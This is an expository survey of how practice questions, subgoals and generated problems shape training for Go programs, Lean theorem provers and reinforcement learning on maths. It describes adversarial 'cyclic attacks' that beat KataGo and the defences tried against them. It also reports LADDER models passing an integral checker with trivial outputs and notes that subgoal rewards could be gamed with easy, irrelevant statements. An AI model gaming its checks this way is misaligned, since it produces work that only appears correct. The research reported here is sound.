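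The KataGo team trained their best network on the problem for a week. About 70% of the games started from the problem or variations on it, and the rest were ordinary games, to keep the network good at those too. The team had begun with an even split but raised the problem's share, partly because its games start on a half-filled board and so contribute fewer positions each. They also made every turn number about equally likely as a starting point. Drawing uniformly from all the variations would have put nearly all the practice at the very end of the game, where by far the most variations are, just as drawing uniformly from a tree's nodes yields mostly leaves and rarely the root.

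KataGo then found most of the surprising moves that people had discovered, and proposed new ones that turn a three-point win for Black into a one- or two-point win for White. The team describes the run as informal. They didn't test whether starting from the problem position alone would have worked, but the original network evidently didn't fail because of a limit on what it could learn.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a more troubling weakness, which researchers found by training a program specifically to beat KataGo. In the program's *cyclic attack*, KataGo surrounds some of the attacker's stones with a ring of its own and fails to detect that the attacker is about to capture the ring. The attacker won 97% of games against a KataGo network that examined about 4,000 positions per move, although amateur players can beat the attacker.

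KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions with such rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The new networks stopped losing to the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers against them and tried two other defences: nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns training against each other, and a Go program built on a vision transformer, a different kind of network.

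| Defence | New attack | Defender's search per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded positions, December 2023 network | Offers of stones that backfire | 512 | 91% |
| Seeded positions, December 2023 network | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Seeded positions, May 2024 network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer, no special training | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

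In the first attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then prevents it from taking one back.

The tiny share of special games might explain why the seeded networks failed. In the nine-round defence, however, 18% of the defender's training games were against the latest attacker, and the defender still could not stop the last attacker. Each defender usually learned to beat the attackers it had met, given enough search. New attacks then changed the size or contents of the ring in ways that matter little to a human player, and the network failed again. It seems to have learned about particular rings rather than the general danger, so training on such games more often is unlikely to solve the problem by itself. The defences did make attacks harder. One new attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round defender at 512 positions per move, but only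 4% at 4,096.

The mismatch coefficient helps explain why these failures are so hard to remove. Its numerator is based on a fixed frequency of visits to each position, but an opponent looking for weaknesses changes those frequencies and can make a position that self-play almost never produces appear in most games. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is a cause, because training only against copies of itself gives a program little incentive to explore strategies that neither side understands.

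### What games have that language lacks

All the positions in a game share one set of rules, so a program can start from almost any of them with the question exactly defined. The board shows nearly everything that matters, and the main exception in Go is the history needed to apply the rule against repeating positions. Sub-questions in language often lack the context needed to answer them. The restarts from partial reasoning keep all the earlier text, so they are closer to game positions than to separate sub-questions.

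A finished game also has a result that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. If AlphaZero misjudges a position, the results of games from that position can correct it, whereas iterated amplification has no external reward to correct a shared mistake. Calculating regret also requires such a result. Without one, a designer can find sub-questions on which the model is uncertain or inconsistent, but not those it answers confidently and wrongly.

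Even a correct game result only corrects mistakes that come up in training. In self-play, both players can overlook the same threat, and then neither loses because of it. Theorem provers trained by expert iteration also have an external check, since a program can verify each proof. But unlike game players, they have no fixed opening position to start from, so they need a supply of statements to prove.

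## Theorem provers trained on their own subgoals

A *formal proof* is a mathematical proof written in a language strict enough for a program to check every step. Lean is the most widely used such language in recent work on theorem provers. A model trained only on proofs that Lean has accepted never trains on a wrong proof, a safeguard that iterated amplification lacks. But the prover's designer still has to choose which statements the model practises on, and a bad choice can do harm even when every proof is correct. The sub-questions here are *subgoals*, intermediate statements whose proofs form part of a larger proof.

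### One theorem, four goals

Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022), in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, give a short example in Lean. The theorem is that if n ≤ m, then n + k ≤ m + k, where all three are natural numbers. The proof has four steps, called *tactics*:

1. `induction k` splits the theorem into two subgoals. The first is n + 0 ≤ m + 0. The second is n + k + 1 ≤ m + k + 1, with n + k ≤ m + k as an extra assumption.
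2. `exact h₀` finishes the first subgoal, which is just the original assumption that n ≤ m.
3. `rw nat.succ_le_succ_iff` applies a library theorem to the second subgoal that removes 1 from both sides. This leaves n + k ≤ m + k.
4. `exact k_ih` finishes that one, because it is the extra assumption from step 1.

After each tactic, Lean returns the subgoals that remain. Proving all of them proves the goal, and if there are none, nothing is left to prove. A separate part of Lean, the kernel, checks the result again because tactics occasionally produce faulty proofs. Each subgoal comes with a list of everything the prover may assume, so it makes sense by itself, unlike many sub-questions in ordinary language.

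Each tactic acts on one goal, so this proof gives four training examples, each pairing a goal with a tactic. Only one has the theorem itself as its goal. The human-written Lean library that Lample and colleagues used has about 24,000 training theorems and 144,000 steps, so theorems make up about 17% of the goals. In Metamath, an older system with much smaller steps, they make up about 3.5%. A prover that chooses one tactic at a time therefore trains on something close to the induced distribution, though nobody planned it.

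Lean's guarantee covers only successes. When a search fails, the statement may be false, or the prover may have missed the proof. That ambiguity is a problem because many provers also train a *critic* to estimate whether a goal is provable, and it needs examples of failure. Lample and colleagues tried a critic that learned to give every unproved goal a score of 0. On a set of algebraic and trigonometric identities, the prover solved 63.1% with this critic, compared with 65.6% with no critic and 78.1% with a critic that learned graded estimates for goals whose status was still open. On new Metamath theorems, however, the prover did equally well with either critic, and better than with none.

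### Which proofs to learn from

HyperTree Proof Search adapts the method behind AlphaZero, with tactics in place of moves. The main difference is that a proof has to deal with every subgoal, whereas a game player can concentrate on the opponent's most likely replies. The search therefore multiplies the subgoals' estimated chances of success. If a tactic leads to two subgoals with chances of 0.9 and 0.1, it scores 0.09.

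A successful search usually proves many goals that the final proof doesn't use. Lample and colleagues tested whether the network should learn from those too, or only from the proof of the root theorem and the subgoals within it. They also compared learning from every proof found with learning only from the shortest.

| Source of training examples | Metamath theorems attempted in training | New Metamath theorems | Identities attempted in training |
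|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest proof of the root | 68.6% | 57.4% | 71.3% |
| Shortest proofs of all solved goals | 65.0% | 58.8% | 78.1% |
| All proofs of the root | 57.4% | 54.8% | 37.5% |
| All proofs of all solved goals | 61.2% | 57.2% | 40.6% |

Training on the extra subgoals improved results on the identities but worsened them on the Metamath theorems that the prover attempted during training. On new Metamath theorems the difference was 14 in 1,000, which could easily be chance. Keeping only the shortest proofs made a much bigger difference, especially for the identities. All the proofs in the table are correct, but many contain detours, which a network learns when it imitates them. Removing wrong answers therefore doesn't ensure that the remaining ones are good training examples.

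The identities also show a clear mismatch between root questions. A program generated an endless supply of random theorems, with proofs, for the network's initial training. The network soon proved all of these, but it never proved more than 36% of the 160 textbook-style identities, even with about as many attempts as the full system made. Once the researchers let it train on its own proofs of the identities, it proved 91.3% of them at some point during training.

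### A ladder of statements

In self-play, a game player faces an opponent of its own strength, so the difficulty rises as the player improves. A prover that fails on a hard theorem has no such opponent. *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han and colleagues, 2022) proposed giving the prover many statements of varied difficulty, without proofs, and training it by expert iteration. In each round, the prover trains on the proofs it has found for easier statements, which should bring some harder ones within reach.

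They tested this on 5,600 inequalities that a program built by combining well-known ones, with seven levels of nesting. Repeated searches without retraining proved none of the 800 inequalities at the deepest level. When the prover was retrained between searches, it solved six of them, although it had seen no example proofs of that difficulty.

Their real target was miniF2F, a set of 488 formal problems, many of them from mathematics competitions, divided into equal validation and test halves. The initial model had learned from Lean's library, which contains general theorems and very few exercises. The researchers wrote 327 textbook problems in Lean by hand to bring the training statements closer to the target. These are the success rates with one attempt per statement on held-out library theorems and the validation half of miniF2F:

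| Training | Library theorems | miniF2F |
|---|---|---|
| Human proofs from the library | 46.7% | 28.4% |
| Plus one round on the model's own library proofs | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Plus eight more rounds on library theorems | 62.6% | 31.3% |
| The same, with inequalities and textbook problems added | 61.7% | 33.6% |

The first round raised the success rate on library theorems by almost ten points but barely helped with competition problems, though later rounds transferred better. Adding statements closer to the competition problems raised the success rate on those problems by another 2.3 points and lowered it on library theorems by 0.9 points. These effects are modest, but Polu and colleagues proved only 100 of their 327 textbook problems, so the progression from easier to harder problems had large gaps. They also found that their models could rarely chain more than two or three difficult steps.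 The models could propose intermediate statements, but these were often shallow.

### From a proof sketch to new training theorems

Many later provers write an entire proof in one go instead of choosing one tactic at a time. Their training question is the whole theorem, so subgoals no longer enter the training distribution automatically. Some systems still split theorems while proving them. *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, which the survey *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) describes, turns an informal proof into a formal outline with holes to fill. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, also turned the holes into training questions:

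1. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model, plans a proof in ordinary language and writes an outline in Lean. Each intermediate claim starts with `have` and ends with `sorry`, a word that Lean accepts in place of a missing proof.
2. A smaller prover, with 7 billion parameters, tries to prove each claim. It may assume the claims that come before it.
3. If it succeeds with all of them, the proofs go into the outline, which gives a complete proof of the original theorem.
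4. Each claim also becomes a training theorem in its own right, in two versions. One includes the earlier claims as premises and the other leaves them out.

Suppose the theorem is that if x + y = 10 and x − y = 2, then xy = 24. A sketch might first claim that x = 6 and then that y = 4. The second claim would give two training theorems. In one, the prover can use x = 6 along with the two equations, so proving y = 4 takes a single subtraction. In the other, it has only the two equations, which is harder because it must find the missing step itself. The first matches the problems the prover gets when it fills in a sketch, and the second is closer to an ordinary theorem.

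A false premise can also make a subgoal worthless for training. If the sketch wrongly claimed that x = 7, that claim would have no proof and would add nothing to the training data. But the next subgoal would include x = 7 as a premise, which contradicts the two equations. Since anything follows from a contradiction, Lean would accept a proof of y = 4 that only points out the contradiction. That proof would be valid but would teach the model nothing about the original problem.

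The researchers added the new theorems to the ordinary training problems for expert iteration. They then selected theorems that the small prover couldn't prove in one go but whose subgoals it had all proved. They combined the subgoal proofs into a full proof of each theorem and attached it to DeepSeek-V3's written plan, which produced a few hundred examples. This is amplification followed by distillation, except that the student was a much larger model, with 671 billion parameters. The examples can't contain false subgoals, because Lean has accepted a proof of every claim.

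The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the large model for correct proofs of whole theorems. The model's proofs often departed from its own plan, so early in this stage they also penalised proofs that left out planned claims. They report that this made proofs more accurate, especially on complex theorems, although Christiano and colleagues had seen such departures as an advantage.

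### What the subgoals contributed

The large model proved 61.9% of the problems in the test half of miniF2F with one attempt per problem, 82.4% with 32 attempts, and 88.9% with 8,192, which was the best published result in April 2025. It also proved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, which come from an undergraduate competition. It proved 6 of 15 recent problems from a high-school competition, while DeepSeek-V3 answered 8 correctly but didn't have to prove its answers.

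These figures don't show how much the subgoals contributed, because the main experiments don't include a model trained without them. The closest comparison is between the two halves of miniF2F. The researchers took the training subgoals from problems in the validation half and kept the test half for evaluation. The system eventually proved 91.0% of the validation problems, only about two points above its score on the test problems. Either practice on the subgoals carried over well to problems that nobody had decomposed, or the subgoals added little.

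Writing a plan before the proof clearly helped the large model, which proved only 78.3% of the test problems without one. The small model's results were less consistent. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the final 7-billion-parameter version proved 23 PutnamBench problems without a written plan and only 11 with one. The large model had failed to prove 13 of those 23. Many of the small model's proofs used two library facts about the sizes of finite sets that the large model's proofs never used.

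Producing good subgoals is also harder than the successes suggest. In *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to obtain them by prompting and report "consistently low success rates", without giving figures. This doesn't contradict the DeepSeek result, because Ren and colleagues kept only sketches in which every claim had a proof, and their few hundred successes could have come with many failures.

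Ji and colleagues still consider subgoals promising, partly because strong provers run out of useful theorems. For reinforcement learning, they kept only statements that a model proved in one to four of eight attempts. This left 3,800 statements for one model and 1,700 for a stronger one. A model learns nothing from a theorem it never proves, but it might learn from one of that theorem's subgoals. They suggest adding subgoals or partial proofs to the prompt when every attempt at a theorem fails.

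### Other ways to find statements

In *Spark-Prover-X1*, Zhou, Lei and colleagues (2025) generated more than four million formal statements, of which existing provers could prove only about half. They used a language model to split the unproved statements into subgoals and added the resulting outlines to their own prover's early training, so it practised splitting theorems rather than proving the parts.

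This loses the protection against wrong answers. Every claim in these outlines, and the final step from the claims to the theorem, ends in `sorry`. Lean can confirm that an outline is well formed, but it would accept false or irrelevant claims. Zhou and colleagues also checked the reasoning behind each split and whether the code matched the plan, but neither check is a proof. The finished 7-billion-parameter model proved 27 PutnamBench problems with 32 attempts each, compared with at most 11 for the small DeepSeek-Prover-V2. It also trained on many other kinds of data, including proofs written by that DeepSeek model, so the outlines may have contributed only a little to the result.

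Subgoals can help a prover without extra training. Zimmer, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Bourbaki*, let existing provers propose subgoals during a search and gave credit for each one that Lean confirmed. With 128 attempts per problem, the small DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 23 PutnamBench problems using this method, up from 15. Without the method, it needed 1,024 attempts per problem to reach 23. STP, a prover that trains on conjectures it generates itself, solved just one more problem with the method. *Solving Formal Math Problems by Decomposition and Iterative Reflection* (2025) also splits problems at proof time, using a general-purpose model with no extra training.

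Search alone provides part of the benefit of decomposition, so a fair test of subgoal training would have to compare models that use the same search. Zimmer and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning could also use their rewards for subgoals. But a proposed subgoal doesn't have to be necessary for the theorem, so a model could then earn rewards by proving easy statements that don't help prove the theorem, and those statements would fill its training data.

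*Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (Ota, Osa and Harada, 2026) goes further and uses no root questions. Its agent works in propositional logic, which deals with statements built with connectives such as "not" and "implies". The agent starts with three axioms and one rule: from X and "X implies Y", conclude Y. At each step it either puts an axiom on a stack or applies the rule to the top two formulas. Whenever the stack holds exactly one formula, the steps so far are a proof of that formula.

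The agent can therefore learn from an attempt that fails. Suppose it tries to prove a theorem and doesn't reach it within seven steps, but the stack holds a single formula after steps 1, 3 and 7. Each of those three formulas becomes a new goal for later attempts. The steps leading to each one become a training example, labelled as if that formula had been the goal.

After six generations, the agent had found tens of thousands of theorems, including 30% of a set of 30 textbook problems. GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, proved about 23% with one try each, whereas the agent had made over a million attempts at its own goals. Relabelling lets the agent learn from nearly every attempt, but it also rewards the agent for reaching easy results, most of which are uninteresting. Ota and colleagues partly addressed this by keeping a small library of theorems for reuse. They discarded special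 cases of more general results, then favoured theorems that the agent had proved once but couldn't reliably prove again. Adding the library to the prompt helped GPT-4o and GPT-5 prove more of the textbook problems. The experiments don't separate the effect of relabelling from that of the library, and it isn't yet known whether the method works in richer systems.

AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, takes the opposite approach on the hardest problems and builds a training set around a single root question. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, first trained it on millions of problems translated automatically into Lean. When it faces one of the hardest problems, the system generates millions of related variants and trains on them while still working on the original. In 2024, AlphaProof and a separate geometry program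 solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score (Google DeepMind, 2024). A variant doesn't have to be part of the original's proof. A similar method works for integrals, and Ren and colleagues say that their training on subgoals rests on the same principle. Centring the training on one problem keeps the practice relevant, but each new problem then needs its own training run.

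### Subgoals from other people's proofs

*FormalML* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether provers that can handle competition problems can easily prove single steps of a proof. It uses 4,937 subgoals from human-written Lean proofs about optimisation and probability. About 79% of the subgoals have a one-line proof, and all of them are true because they come from finished proofs.

The subgoals look quite unlike competition problems. One is to prove that a · ‖x − y‖ is at least 0, given that a is positive. This follows immediately because a length can't be negative, but the statement also includes a matrix, a third vector and two inequalities that the proof doesn't need. Other subgoals depend on a particular lemma, which the prover has to recall or find.

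The table compares four 7-billion-parameter provers on these subgoals and on the test half of miniF2F. The miniF2F figures come from Ren et al. and Ji et al.

| Prover | miniF2F, 32 attempts | FormalML, 1 attempt | FormalML, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | About 50% | 21.4% | 59.3% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, no written plan | 68.0% | 16.9% | 62.1% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, with written plan | 75.6% | 18.4% | 39.5% |
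| STP | 57.7% (128 attempts) | 27.0% | 63.2% |

The prover that did best on competition problems did worst on subgoals at 32 attempts. With one attempt and a written plan, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved 58.6% of the miniF2F problems but only 18.4% of these subgoals, most of which a person had proved in one line. Yang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that models trained for hard competitions may overthink simple steps, and that some provers have become too specialised in competition mathematics.

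DeepSeek-Prover-V2 trained on subgoals, unlike its predecessor. It did worse than its predecessor with a single attempt and, without a written plan, only slightly better with 32 attempts. The two models differ in many other ways, so this isn't evidence that subgoal training did harm. But it does suggest that training on the subgoals of competition problems doesn't teach a model to fill gaps in proofs in general. The subject matter and the surrounding assumptions seem to matter more than whether a statement came from a larger proof.

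Some of the difficulty lay in finding the right lemma. For the 2,049 subgoals that need a lemma, the researchers gave the provers ten candidates that included the correct ones. Without a written plan, DeepSeek-Prover-V2's success rate rose from 58.4% to 69.3% at 32 attempts. STP's fell from 57.7% to 56.4%, which the researchers attribute to the lack of such lists in its training.

Training on more suitable statements also helped. Yang, Zhang and colleagues extracted 88,174 subgoals from five other Lean libraries, had two provers attempt each one eight times, and trained the provers on the correct proofs. One round of this training substantially improved results on FormalML, especially when the provers had only one attempt. We would expect this improvement if the original weakness came from the choice of training statements. But the researchers didn't train a comparison model on whole theorems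 from the same libraries, so the gain may come from the libraries' subject matter and style rather than from practising on subgoals.

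## Generated practice problems for a target that is too hard

A theorem prover learns nothing from a theorem it never proves. The same obstacle arises whenever a model trains by reinforcement learning on answers that are simply right or wrong. In GRPO, a widely used training method, the model writes a group of answers to one question, and each answer gets an *advantage*:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

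Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every answer in the group is wrong, each reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The same happens if every answer is right. In *LILO*, Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) prove that most existing methods fail to learn from either kind of question.

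Suppose the model solves a question with probability p on each attempt. A group of G answers then contains both right and wrong ones with probability

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G.

If the model has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly, a group of 32 answers has a 97% chance of including at least one correct answer. If the model's chance is 0.1%, the group's chance is only 3%. If the model's chance is zero, more attempts don't help, and it has to learn from other questions first. Several systems generate those questions automatically. They differ in how they check the answers and in what connects the generated questions to the root questions.

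### Easier is not enough

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied a puzzle in which several paths run outwards from a central point. The model is given a list of connections between points and must write down the path from the centre to a given end point. The target puzzles had ten paths of ten points each, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters never found the right path. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed, as did three methods meant to help when rewards are rare. Two of these methods give credit to individual steps that raise the chance of success, but no step can raise it if every continuation fails.

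Mixing in an equal number of smaller puzzles, each with five paths of five points, made ordinary reinforcement learning work. A model trained only on the smaller puzzles solved about 65% of the target puzzles, and one trained on the mix solved about 85%.

Two other sets of easy puzzles didn't help. When the easy puzzles had only two paths, the model learned to try two paths and then commit to an answer, which fails when there are ten. When the paths were only two points long, it learned to look up the answer in the list and never learned to backtrack. In both cases the average training reward levelled off at about 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the mix and none of the hard half. Easier questions therefore help only if they require the same skill as the target, and we can't tell whether they do from their success rate alone.

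### One integral and its variants

In *LADDER*, Simonds and Yoshiyama (2025) had a model write its own easier variants of integrals. An *easier variant* is a simplified version of a problem that need not be part of its solution. The system first collects ways to change an integral, such as lowering an exponent or simplifying a denominator. It then suggests three to five of these to the model and asks for ten variants at a time. The model also writes variants of each variant, down to three levels below the original. Asking only for easier versions had produced repetitive questions, so the researchers also asked the model to think like different mathematicians and varied the randomness of its output.

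Here is one path through a tree from the paper, with the answers worked out:

| Level | Integrate | Answer | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (x² + 1) / (x⁴ + 2x² + 1) | arctan x | Rewrite the denominator as (x² + 1)² and cancel |
| 1 | x² / (x⁴ + 1) | A sum of logarithms and arctangents containing √2 | Factor the denominator into two quadratics and split the fraction |
| 2 | 1 / (x² + 1) | arctan x | Recall a standard result |
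| 3 | 1 / x² | −1/x | Apply the power rule |

The level 1 variant is harder than the original. The change to the denominator removed the factor that cancels, leaving an integral that takes most students a page to solve. The level 2 variant is what remains of the original after cancelling, so it would be a sub-question. The answer at level 3, −1/x, is not used in solving the original.

In LADDER, the model attempts each variant separately, and its answer isn't used in any other problem. An error on one variant therefore can't spread to another problem, whereas in iterated amplification a wrong answer to a sub-question can spoil the training target for the question above it. However, the whole benefit of training on variants has to come from generalisation.

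A program can check any proposed integral numerically, so no one has to supply the answers. LADDER's program picks five random points, takes a short interval around each, and tests whether the proposed answer matches the area under the curve to within 1%. Early models got past this check by returning trivial outputs such as the integral sign itself, so the researchers added filters to reject them.

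### What the variants achieved

Simonds and Yoshiyama began with 110 integrals that GPT-4o could solve but a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters could not. They kept 100 for testing and generated about 5,000 variants from the other ten. They trained the Llama model only on the variants, so its training data contained no root questions. The model's accuracy on the test integrals rose from 1% to 82%.

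For comparison, LADDER trained the same model on the ten original problems without variants. Its accuracy never exceeded 3% and fell to zero within 30 steps. Training also rewarded correct formatting, so it could still change the model when it got every integral wrong. This might explain the fall.

The comparison shows that the ten hard problems were not enough, but the other run also used far more problems, 5,000 instead of ten. A third run on 5,000 easy textbook integrals would have shown whether deriving the problems from the target mattered. The number of variants clearly mattered, since accuracy kept rising as the researchers added more, though more slowly beyond about 6,000.

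About 8% of the variants were effectively unsolvable (a computer algebra program couldn't solve them within five seconds), and many more were harder than their parent problems. These variants did little harm because the model earned no reward on them, but they wasted computation. Practice on variants taught the model single techniques better than how to combine them, and after training it still struggled with integrals that require several techniques together.

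The researchers then applied the method to a stronger model with 7 billion parameters and the 2025 qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee, an annual contest with 20 questions. They generated 9,000 variants from the exams of 2010 to 2024, asking for 70% of the variants to be easier than the original problems and 30% to be equally difficult. They stopped at two levels of variants because third-level variants had become trivial and had little to do with the original problems. The model's score rose from 50% to 73%, roughly the level needed to qualify.

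### Practising for a single test question

Simonds and Yoshiyama generated about 800 variants of each test question that the model still got wrong and trained the model on them for 100 steps. They restored the model's earlier parameters before moving on to the next question. This *test-time reinforcement learning* raised the score from 73% to 90%, or three to four more correct answers. AlphaProof similarly builds its practice around one hard theorem.

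The 90% score counts a question as solved if a correct answer appeared at any point during the 100 steps, so it isn't a single-attempt score. The method still beat the 73% model when that model had 100 attempts at each question, so the practice did more than provide extra chances. It also relied on the earlier training, because 100 steps of practice starting from the original 7-billion-parameter model solved none of the additional questions that the full method had solved. Training narrowly on variants of one root question seems to work only after broader practice has made those variants useful.

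### Checking that a practice problem is part of the solution

Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VERIFY-RL*, use differentiation, where fixed rules split a problem into parts. By the chain rule, the derivative of sin(x²) is cos(x²) · 2x, and 2x is the derivative of x². Differentiating x² is therefore a true sub-question of differentiating sin(x²). A program accepts a smaller problem only if it passes three checks:

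- **Easier:** it has fewer functions nested inside one another. The rule for sums also allows an equal number.
- **Helpful:** its answer appears as a term or factor in the answer to the larger problem.
- **Related:** it follows from the larger problem by the chain, product or sum rule.

Differentiating sin(cos(tan(x²))) by the chain rule requires the derivative of cos(tan(x²)), which requires that of tan(x²), which requires that of x². The model practises these in reverse order, so it meets each problem only after those it depends on.

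The researchers obtained 847 training problems from 50 hard problems, at five levels of nesting. The easiest level made up 37% of the training problems and the hardest 5%, while each level made up a fifth of the test. A model with 1.5 billion parameters improved from 57.0% to 79.6% overall, and from 32% to 68% at the hardest level. It had already reached 51% at that level before it trained on any of the hardest problems, which is direct evidence that practice on parts of a problem can improve performance on the whole problem.

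The researchers also trained the model without some of the checks:

| Training problems | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| All three checks | 79.6% |
| Without "related" | 73.8% |
| Without "helpful" | 69.2% |
| Without "easier" | 62.4% |
| Easier problems chosen at random | 60.2% |
| No training | 57.0% |

The random problems, which were easier than the targets but otherwise unrelated to them, provide the comparison that LADDER lacks. They gave a gain of only 3.2 points, compared with 22.6 for problems that passed all the checks. Order also mattered, since the same problems gave 70.2% in random order and 64.8% when the hardest came first.

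The test had only 20 problems per level, so small differences between rows mean little. The untrained model already solved about a third of the hardest problems, so the experiment doesn't show that verified parts can get training started when a model solves none of them. The paper's "no decomposition" row has the same score as the untrained model, so we can't tell from it what training on the 50 hard problems alone would have achieved.

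Qasim and colleagues report that 21.6% of LADDER-style variants fail at least one of their checks. They estimate that this would reduce the gain by 4.8 points, a figure they got by multiplying 21.6% by the total gain of 22.6 points, not by training on such variants. A variant that fails the "helpful" check may still teach something. The integral of 1/x² would fail it, yet a model trained on variants of this kind reached 82%. The checks are a good way to guarantee relevance where they apply, but differentiation is unusually convenient because its rules always break a problem into easier ones. Integration has no comparable set of rules.

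### Judging a question by its effect on the target

A *stepping stone* is a generated question meant to make a particular harder question, the target, solvable. It can be a part of the target, a special case of it, or a different problem that needs the same idea. *Asking the Right Questions* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) scores a stepping stone by the share of attempts that solve the target when the stone and its solution are in the prompt. One model writes the stone, and a second model solves it and then attempts the target.

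They generated 20 stones for each of 160 competition problems and tried each stone 20 times. To avoid rewarding luck, they used half of the attempts to pick the best stone and the other half to measure it. The best stones raised the success rate by an average of 13 percentage points when the question-writer reasoned at length and 5 when it reasoned briefly. The best of 20 random competition-style questions, written without seeing the target, gave no gain, so just having another solved problem in the prompt didn't help.

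A designer can't pick the best stone this way in normal use, because that requires the target's answer. Without selection, stones raised the success rate on the hardest set of problems only from 69.8% to 72.8%, and many individual stones made the solver worse. Hu and colleagues suggest this may be because some stones are misleading and others are unsolvable, in which case the prompt contains a wrong solution that the solver treats as correct. They didn't test how much each contributes. Harm from unsolvable stones would be a clear difference from LADDER, where an unsolvable variant only wastes computation.

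They also used the scores to train question-writers. For each of 918 older competition problems, they generated 20 stones, then trained the writer first to imitate the best and then to prefer the best to the worst. The average benefit of stones from an 8-billion-parameter writer rose from 0.6 to 3.1 points. As with ModularQA's decomposer, this training changes which questions the solver receives but not what it can answer. The stones that worked best for one model helped other models about as much as the stones that scored best for those models.

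Longer chains of stepping stones worked only if the writer could still see the target. When it read the target and all the earlier stones before writing the next, going from one stone to three raised the average success rate by 3.9 points with the strongest writer. When it read only the previous stone, results fluctuated or got worse. Each step in such a chain can move a little further from the target, and the writer has no way to correct the drift. LADDER's trivial third-level variants probably have the same cause.

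### Paying the teacher for the student's progress

Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, train the solver as well as the question-writer. Their system, SOAR, starts with two copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, a teacher and a student. The targets are competition problems that the model failed in all of 128 attempts. One round works like this:

1. The teacher writes several sets of 64 questions, with answers, without seeing any target problem.
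2. A copy of the student trains briefly on each set.
3. Each trained copy attempts a sample of the target problems. The reward for a set is the copy's accuracy minus that of the student before this training, averaged over several runs.
4. The teacher trains on these rewards, and the student copies are discarded. If recent rewards average more than one percentage point, the best copy becomes the new student.

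Only step 3 connects the generated questions to the root distribution. A question can be about anything, as long as practising on the set it belongs to helps with the targets.

A student trained only on the hard problems correctly answered 9.6% of held-out problems from the MATH collection at least once in 32 attempts. Adding the generated questions that had led to new students raised this to about 19%, while giving the student trained only on hard problems four times as many attempts per question during training added only 2.8 percentage points. The gains are modest, since a single attempt still succeeded only about 2% of the time. The generated questions also helped on a third set of competition problems not used to train the teacher, so they weren't narrowly fitted to the targets.

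Adding MATH's ordinary training problems helped more than adding the generated questions, which produced three-quarters as large a gain. A random sample of 128 of these real problems did about as well as all 6,750. A designer who already has a suitable set of easier problems therefore has little reason to train a teacher.

Many of the teacher's useful questions were flawed. Another language model judged that only 63% were well posed and 32.8% had a fully correct answer. One requires finding "the value of x" in f(x) = (x² + 1)/(x − 1), but gives no value for f(x) and lists 2 as the answer. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that when a model is stuck, a question's structure and topic matter more than whether its answer is correct. This is surprising given that every training proof in theorem proving is correct, and the conclusion may not hold for models that already solve many of their targets.

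The method takes a lot of compute because every reward requires training a student. *CompassPlay* (2026) rebuilt it for a coding model, and 20 rounds took 109 GPU-hours. Each round produced only two to four different rewards, shared among 256 questions, and the model ended up worse at coding than when it started. This was a single run that had to change several details of the method, so it isn't a fair test of the original, but it shows how little information each round can provide.

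### Rewarding questions for being hard enough

Measuring difficulty takes much less computation, since the solver only has to attempt each question several times. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model writes and solves small programming tasks. In each task, it must predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits examples. Running the code provides the correct answer. The reward for writing a task is 1 minus the solver's success rate, or zero if the solver always or never succeeds.

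Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use mathematics questions, which they can't check by running code. They take the solver's most common answer as correct and reward questions for which about half of its answers agree with that one. With p as the share that agree, the reward before any penalties is

1 − 2 × |p − ½|.

| Successful or agreeing answers out of 10 | Reward in Absolute Zero | Reward in R-Zero |
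|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Can't occur |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

If the solver makes ten attempts at each task, Absolute Zero gives the highest reward to a task solved exactly once. But the solver often fails all ten attempts at a task that hard, and the task then gets no reward. For a task with a true success rate of p, the average reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)¹⁰, which is highest when p is about 23%. The two systems therefore favour somewhat different levels of difficulty.

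In both cases, the reward doesn't depend on a root question. Zhao and colleagues show the question-writer some of its earlier tasks and ask for different ones, while Huang and colleagues ask only for mathematics problems. Training this way can still produce useful transfer. A 7-billion-parameter coding model improved by an average of 15.2 points on mathematics tests after training only on its own programming tasks.

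If the reward depends only on difficulty, the model that writes the questions can get full reward by repeating one kind of question that reliably produces the right success rate. R-Zero subtracts a penalty equal to the share of the batch that has similar wording, so a question with a reward of 1 gets 0.6 if 40% of the batch resembles it. Removing the penalty lowered the average mathematics score from 49.1 to 45.8.

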